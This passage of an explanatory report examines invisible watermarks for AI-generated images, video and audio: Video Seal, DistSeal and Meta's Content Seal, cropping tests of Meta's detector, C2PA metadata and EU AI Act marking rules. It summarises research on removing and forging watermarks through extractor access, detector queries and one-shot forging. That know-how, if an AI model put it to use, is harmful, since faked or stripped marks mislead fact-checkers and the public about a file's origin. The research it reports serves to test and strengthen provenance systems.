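*VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) independently tested the 96-bit version of Video Seal and three rival watermarks on 1,350 videos from Stable Video Diffusion, Sora and Hunyuan Video, and used real YouTube clips to measure false positives. A video counted as marked if at least 67 of the 96 bits matched, which happens by chance less than once in 10,000 times. Without attacks or edits, all the methods made almost no errors. Ordinary edits generally had to damage the picture noticeably to remove the watermarks.

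Attackers who had the extractor made every marked video read as unmarked by making small changes to the frames. This worked against Video Seal and the two rivals that the researchers had the resources to include, though Video Seal withstood slightly larger changes than the others.

The ranking reversed when attackers could only submit videos to a detector and see its answers. Video Seal was then much easier to remove than the two rivals, even when no pixel changed by more than 5% of the brightness range. This comparison used only 40 realistic videos from one generator. It may also be a little unfair to Video Seal, because *VideoMarkBench* averaged the bit accuracies of individual frames. Meta's design first averages the extractor's scores for each bit across frames, and *VideoMarkBench* found this kind of averaging more robust.

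The rule for combining results from individual frames can also favour resistance to removal over resistance to forgery, or the reverse. If software flags a video once a small, fixed number of frames read as marked, an attacker has to clean most of the frames to remove the watermark but forge only a few to fake it. Requiring a majority of frames makes forgery harder and removal easier.

### Forgery

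Jiang and colleagues needed smaller changes to forge a watermark than to remove one when they had access to the extractor. They attribute this to the networks being trained on edits that damage a watermark, but rarely on attempts to imitate one. Without the extractor, forgery was much harder. Ordinary edits almost never caused an unmarked video to be detected as watermarked, and the watermarking methods were fairly resistant to attackers who could query a detector.

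FAIR's own later work suggests that an attacker can forge an image watermark from a single marked image. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2025) describes WMForger, a method that transfers the watermark to other images and can also remove it. The attacker needs no access to the watermarking model, its detector or the unmarked original. Earlier forgery methods needed matched pairs of marked and unmarked images, or thousands of images with the same hidden message. The researchers tested WMForger on four post-hoc watermarks, including Video Seal, with 100 marked images for each. They concluded that it forges watermarks effectively and that the results call the security of current methods into question.

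Keeping the extractor secret does not prevent this kind of forgery, and neither does a strict detection threshold, which limits only accidental matches. A unique payload for each file offers some protection, because a copied watermark still carries the payload of the image it came from. If the provider keeps a record of that image, software or a person can compare the two images and notice that they differ. Kazempourradi and colleagues recommend treating a match as a pointer to a possible record, which someone must confirm, and never as proof of authenticity.

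That check cannot be used when every file carries the same payload, as with a general "made by AI" mark. In-model watermarks have this weakness by design, and anyone with the generator can produce as many marked images as they like.

### Publishing an image generator

In-model watermarks are still the better choice for a company that publishes its generator, since users can skip a post-hoc step. Rebuffi and colleagues set out to make a watermark that "cannot be disabled" even in an open-source model, and Meta says in its catalogue that their method, DistSeal, "secures open-source models". Those descriptions are too strong for in-model watermarks in general, because outside researchers have removed Stable Signature from a published model. An in-model watermark makes detection harder to evade. It also marks the output of everyone who uses the model without trying to evade detection, which may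 be the larger benefit.

DistSeal's published bit accuracies measure how well its watermark survives image edits, and a watermark that survives cropping may not survive changes to the model. DistSeal also takes more training than Stable Signature. Its decoder version needs 10,000 iterations of 16 images each, while Stable Signature needs 100 iterations of four images each. Putting the watermark in a diffusion network takes 100,000 training steps, though a provider has to do this only once per release.

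The effect on image quality is small. Before the watermark was trained into the model, marking latents raised FID from 10.66 to 11.42, while marking pixels raised it to 10.84.

A provider can publish an image generator that watermarks its output while keeping the extractor private. This protects against the most effective attacks on individual images, but then only the provider can check images for the watermark.

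### Publishing the watermarking tools

Meta has also released embedders and extractors, including trained weights, so outsiders can test its claims. Kazempourradi and colleagues did so and found that a moderate crop defeats Video Seal. Meta has published WMForger's code too, so other developers can test their own watermarks against it.

The tools' licences differ in whether they allow commercial use. Meta released most of Stable Signature's code under terms that forbid it. The code and weights of AudioSeal, Video Seal, Pixel Seal and ChunkySeal carry the MIT licence, which allows it, though Meta initially restricted AudioSeal's weights to non-commercial use. WAM's code and its weights trained on the SA-1B image collection also have an MIT licence, but its weights trained on the COCO collection remain non-commercial. Meta's catalogue describes its tools simply as "Open weights, MIT Licensed",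 so a company should check the licence of the particular code and weights it plans to use.

San Roman and colleagues, who developed AudioSeal, concluded that its training code can be public but that the detector's weights should stay confidential for security. Meta has nevertheless published the weights for both of AudioSeal's networks. If a company deploys them unchanged, every attacker has the same access as the one in San Roman and colleagues' test who had the detector's weights and defeated detection with little loss of quality. Video Seal's public extractor creates the same problem.

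A company can use the public code to train its own networks and keep those weights secret. San Roman and colleagues' second attacker had the same design and training data but different weights, and the attack became much less effective. This suggests that secrecy helps, but the test covered only one form of removal, on speech, in 2024. It does not show that secret weights would stop WMForger, which needs neither the weights nor the code. The company would also have to repeat the robustness and false-positive tests on its own networks, because results for Meta's published weights may not carry over. If its weights leaked, it could train a new pair for future files, but files it had already marked would remain vulnerable to attacks using the old extractor.

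Secret weights also make it harder for journalists, rival platforms and the public to check a file. The company can offer them a detection service, but *VideoMarkBench* found that a detector's answers alone can guide an attacker towards removing the watermark. In one of its two such tests, most of the improvement in image quality came within the first 100 queries, so a daily limit in the hundreds might do little. Restricting the service to trusted organisations would reduce the risk, but most people would then have no way to check a suspicious file themselves.

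## How does Meta use watermarks, and what do content-provenance rules require?

### Watermarking video on Meta's platforms

In November 2025, Meta described how it adds invisible watermarks to videos on its own platforms. One use is detecting AI-generated clips. If two people post the same video on Instagram Reels, a watermark can also help show who uploaded it first. It can identify the device or software that made a recording, such as Meta's Ray-Ban glasses.

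Meta cites Video Seal as an example of the best current methods, but does not name the model it runs. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) reports, however, that Meta has used AudioSeal on generated audio in its public AI products.

Watermarking software has to decode a video, add the signal and compress the result again. Neural networks usually run fastest on GPUs, but the GPUs available for this service had no video encoders, so every frame had to go back to an ordinary processor (CPU) for compression. Moving large frames between the GPUs and CPU left the GPUs underused. Loading the model also took up much of the processing time, even though the model is small.

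Meta's engineers therefore tried running everything on CPUs. At first this took more than twice as long. After they tuned the settings, the time for a single job was within 5% of the GPU time, and they could run several jobs in parallel without slowing any of them down. Meta concluded that CPUs could do this work at much lower cost.

The engineers also had to limit the watermark's effect on bitrate, which bit accuracy does not measure. A watermark adds fine detail that the codec has to store. The first version raised the bitrate by about 20%, so people would have needed more bandwidth to watch a marked video. The engineers removed most of this increase by choosing more carefully which frames to mark.

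Some watermarked videos had visible artifacts despite high scores on two standard quality metrics, so the engineers relied on people to inspect clips. Meta reports excellent accuracy and a minimal effect on bitrate for the finished system, but gives no figures for either.

### Content Seal and its public detector

Meta released the image generator Muse Image on 7 July 2026, with a post titled *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video*. Every image Muse Image makes carries an invisible watermark, Content Seal. In March, Meta's Oversight Board, an expert body that rules on content disputes, had urged the company to invest in stronger detection tools. The Board was also concerned that Meta watermarked its own AI tools' output inconsistently.

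Meta has not said which published method, if any, Content Seal uses. It told Engadget that this version is proprietary and that it had previously released open-source versions of the technology (*Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*). That suggests a connection with FAIR's work, but Meta's catalogue of open watermarking tools does not mention Content Seal. Test results for Pixel Seal or any other published model may therefore not apply to Content Seal.

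Meta also previewed a web page where people can check an image for Content Seal. When Engadget's reporter tried it, the detector recognised newly generated images, edited images and screenshots, but not images from Meta's earlier models. The reporter reached a daily limit after a handful of uploads. Such a low limit is inconvenient for fact-checkers, but it also hinders attackers who query the detector.

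### What happened when people cropped the images

Meta said in its launch post that Content Seal stays in place "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Reuters tested the cropping claim that same week, in a story carried by GDN Online. Its journalists generated 40 images with Muse Image, and the detector verified all of them. After the journalists cropped the images to between about a third and a half of their original size, the detector failed to verify 22 of them (55%).

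Meta replied that the tool was a preview. It said the watermark should survive common edits but that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is roughly 40% to 69%. Even 40% is high for such a common edit. Cropping a widescreen picture to a vertical one for a phone keeps only 32% of it, even at full height.

A later test had a similar result. AI or Not, a company that sells a competing detector, found that Meta's tool recognised 101 of 103 untouched Meta AI images but only 36 of 102 cropped ones. The subject of the picture made a large difference:

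| Cropped images | Recognised by Meta's detector |
|---|---|
| Landscapes and scenes | 5 of 52 (10%) |
| Portraits, food and objects | 31 of 50 (62%) |

One possible explanation is that landscapes contain more sky and other smooth areas, where a watermark is hard to hide. AI or Not did not test this or publish the size of its crops. It reports that its own passive detector detected 98% of the cropped images. But every image in the test came from Meta AI, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

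Neither test included genuine photographs, so neither measured how often Meta's detector wrongly reports a watermark. There appears to be no later test showing whether Meta has fixed the cropping problem. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Is that image real?* still presented the detector as a way to check Meta AI images.

An image watermark can survive heavy cropping. In 2023, Stable Signature detected its watermark in 84% of images cropped to a tenth of the picture, with a very strict limit on false positives. Meta has not published Content Seal's payload or detection threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether a failure to detect the watermark after cropping comes from a weak signal, a cautious threshold or something else.

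The failures matter more because Meta tells users in its FAQ that a negative result makes it "unlikely" that Meta AI generated or edited the image. This is poor guidance for cropped images, since the detector missed more than half of the cropped Meta images in both tests. OpenAI is more careful. Its public tool gives no definite conclusion when it finds no watermark or metadata, according to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

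### C2PA metadata

OpenAI's tool checks for a watermark and for C2PA metadata. C2PA is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that maintains an open standard for recording a file's origin and edits. The company that makes the file signs this record with a private cryptographic key. Software can then verify who signed the record and detect later changes to the record or the image, but it can't verify that the record is true.

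A signed record can hold much more information than a watermark, including the date, the software and a list of edits, but it is also much easier to lose. OpenAI notes that even resizing an image or changing its file format can remove the record, so the company adds a watermark as a more durable second signal.

A watermark can also help recover lost metadata. The provider keeps a copy of the signed record in a registry and puts an identifier for it in the watermark's payload. Software can then read the identifier from a copy of the image that has lost its metadata and retrieve the record. Engineers call this a soft binding. The software has to recover the identifier exactly, which is harder than detecting that a watermark is present.

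An image's metadata and its watermark can contradict each other. Suppose someone opens a watermarked AI image in an editing program that signs a new record without mentioning AI. The metadata then describes an ordinary edited picture, while the watermark identifies an image generator, and both pass their checks. A conflict can also arise if someone forges an AI watermark on a photograph that has a genuine record from a camera. Software must read both signals to detect the conflict, and it then needs a rule for what to tell the user.

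Google's SynthID watermark is the closest thing to a shared system. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI among the companies working with it. Meta's detector doesn't read SynthID watermarks or C2PA metadata, so someone with an image of unknown origin has to check it with Meta's tool separately.

### What EU law requires

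Under Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, companies that provide systems for generating audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technology must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act does not specify a technique or how much editing a mark must survive.

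The obligation took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Muse Image came out less than four weeks before 2 August, so it qualified for the extension if Meta had released it in the EU by that date. The extension has now expired.

The amendments also give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, stronger powers over the systems it supervises. It can inspect a company's premises, order changes and impose fines. To compel a company to comply, it can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or worldwide turnover per day.

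The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how companies can meet the marking rules. It concludes that no single technique currently satisfies all four of the Act's requirements, so signatories that provide image, audio or video generators commit to at least two layers of marking: digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They can add the watermark during or after generation, and can use another company's technology. The code does not mention C2PA, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, considers it the only technology that meets the metadata requirements.

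IPTC's reading of the code identifies several further commitments:

- Signatories must, where feasible, preserve existing metadata marks when a user gives their system a marked file to transform.
- Their terms of use must forbid people from deliberately stripping the metadata.
- They must let the public check for their marks free of charge, through an online service, downloadable software or a public specification that others can implement.
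- By 2 February 2027 they must make their detectors interoperable. A shared system could send each query to the right detector, or the file could carry a public signpost naming the detector to use.

The interoperability commitment could make the biggest practical difference, because fact-checkers now have to upload an image to one company's detector after another. With a signpost, they would know which detector to use, provided the signpost survives the same edits as the watermark.

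Content that cannot easily leave a closed product needs only one layer, and so does free-form text, because it has nowhere to store metadata. A company can also replace the two layers with a single technique if it proves to the authorities that the technique works at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own documented tests as evidence, subject to official review.

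The European Commission (2026) lists Meta among the 103 signatories of the code's section for providers, in a list last updated on 18 November. Meta is not on the list for the second section, which covers organisations that use AI to publish deepfakes or certain kinds of text. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models, arguing that it restricted innovation (Kroet, 2025).

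According to the European Commission, companies that sign the code can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, while other companies have to show that their own measures are adequate, and different national authorities will assess them individually. However, the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

Content Seal provides the watermark layer for images. Meta's detector, as it stood in July, would probably need work because it covered only one family of images, limited daily use and had no link to other companies' systems. Reinisch (2026) still called it a "research demo" in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*. It is harder to judge whether the cropping failures would breach Article 50(2), because the law sets no minimum detection rate.

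California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, is similarly vague. It requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as technically feasible. The state has moved the law's start date to match the EU's, as Nemecek and colleagues note.

### The case for standards first

Nemecek and colleagues argue that rules of this kind invite symbolic compliance. They don't object to a law that leaves the numbers to another body, as the US Clean Air Act does when it directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollution limits. But no agency or standards body has yet supplied the numbers for watermarks.

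The researchers also believe that companies have little reason to fill the gap. A company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, whether or not outsiders can test it. Publishing the detector helps attackers, while controlling access to it requires secure systems for managing keys and users. A company that marks its output more thoroughly than its rivals may lose customers to them. The Trump administration added to the uncertainty by rescinding a 2023 executive order that had promoted watermarking.

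Their remedy combines technical standards, independent testing and penalties. They point to how the US government approves cryptographic products. Accredited private laboratories test each product against a published standard, and a federal agency, NIST, validates the results. A watermarking company would have to give testers a detector, keys or something similar so that they could reproduce the results, but it would not have to reveal how its model works.

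To illustrate the problem, Nemecek and colleagues tested three of Meta's open models and Google's text watermark. They made five outputs with each and counted how many remained detectable after two kinds of edit.

| Watermark | Unedited | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 5 of 5 | Changed speed: 0 of 5 | Noise: 1 of 5 |
| Pixel Seal (images) | 5 of 5 | JPEG compression: 5 of 5 | Noise: 5 of 5 |
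| Video Seal | 5 of 5 | Changed speed: 5 of 5 | Noise: 4 of 5 |
| SynthID-Text | 4 of 5 | Paraphrase: 0 of 5 | Summary: 0 of 5 |

The image and video results depend partly on a lenient threshold. The researchers counted a file as marked if its bit accuracy was at least 0.578, which almost 1% of unmarked files would reach. If the threshold allowed only one false positive in a million, one more noisy image would fail, leaving 18 of the 20 edited images and videos detectable. That is still a good result, though none of the edits involved cropping.

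AudioSeal's failure on clips with changed speed seems to contradict its developers' near-perfect result for speech played 25% faster. One possible reason is that Nemecek and colleagues used clips from AudioGen, which generates sound effects, whereas AudioSeal's developers designed it for speech. Another is that the developers reported AUC, which can remain high even if every marked clip scores below AudioSeal's normal threshold of 0.5. A platform using that threshold would miss those clips. The disagreement supports the argument for common tests, but five clips are too few to estimate how often AudioSeal would fail in practice.

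### The case for using imperfect watermarks now

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Reuters that watermarking doesn't have to be foolproof to be worthwhile. She said catching 90% of cases would still be "a great leap from 0". Even a removable watermark can identify images from people who don't try to hide the images' origin.

Nemecek and colleagues accept that regulators cannot set thresholds until someone consolidates the existing benchmarks. Companies also have a practical reason to deploy watermarks before then, since deployment can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, as Meta found with the 20% increase in bitrate. The EU code follows this approach by accepting internal tests for now.

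The argument for early use is convincing as long as people treat a missing watermark as no evidence either way. The argument also depends on how well the watermark works. Barrington's 90% figure was hypothetical, and Meta's detector recognised 45% of cropped images in the Reuters test and 35% in AI or Not's test.

Reinisch, who runs Meta's public policy in Europe, raises a different concern about regulation, that a growing number of labels and disclosures could overwhelm people. Massin makes the same point for Google. This is a reasonable objection to more visible labels, but it hardly applies to shared tests for invisible watermarks, which would add nothing to anyone's screen. A test with a fixed crop size and a minimum detection rate would have shown before July whether Content Seal survives cropping. Without such a test, Meta can decide for itself which crops count as heavy.
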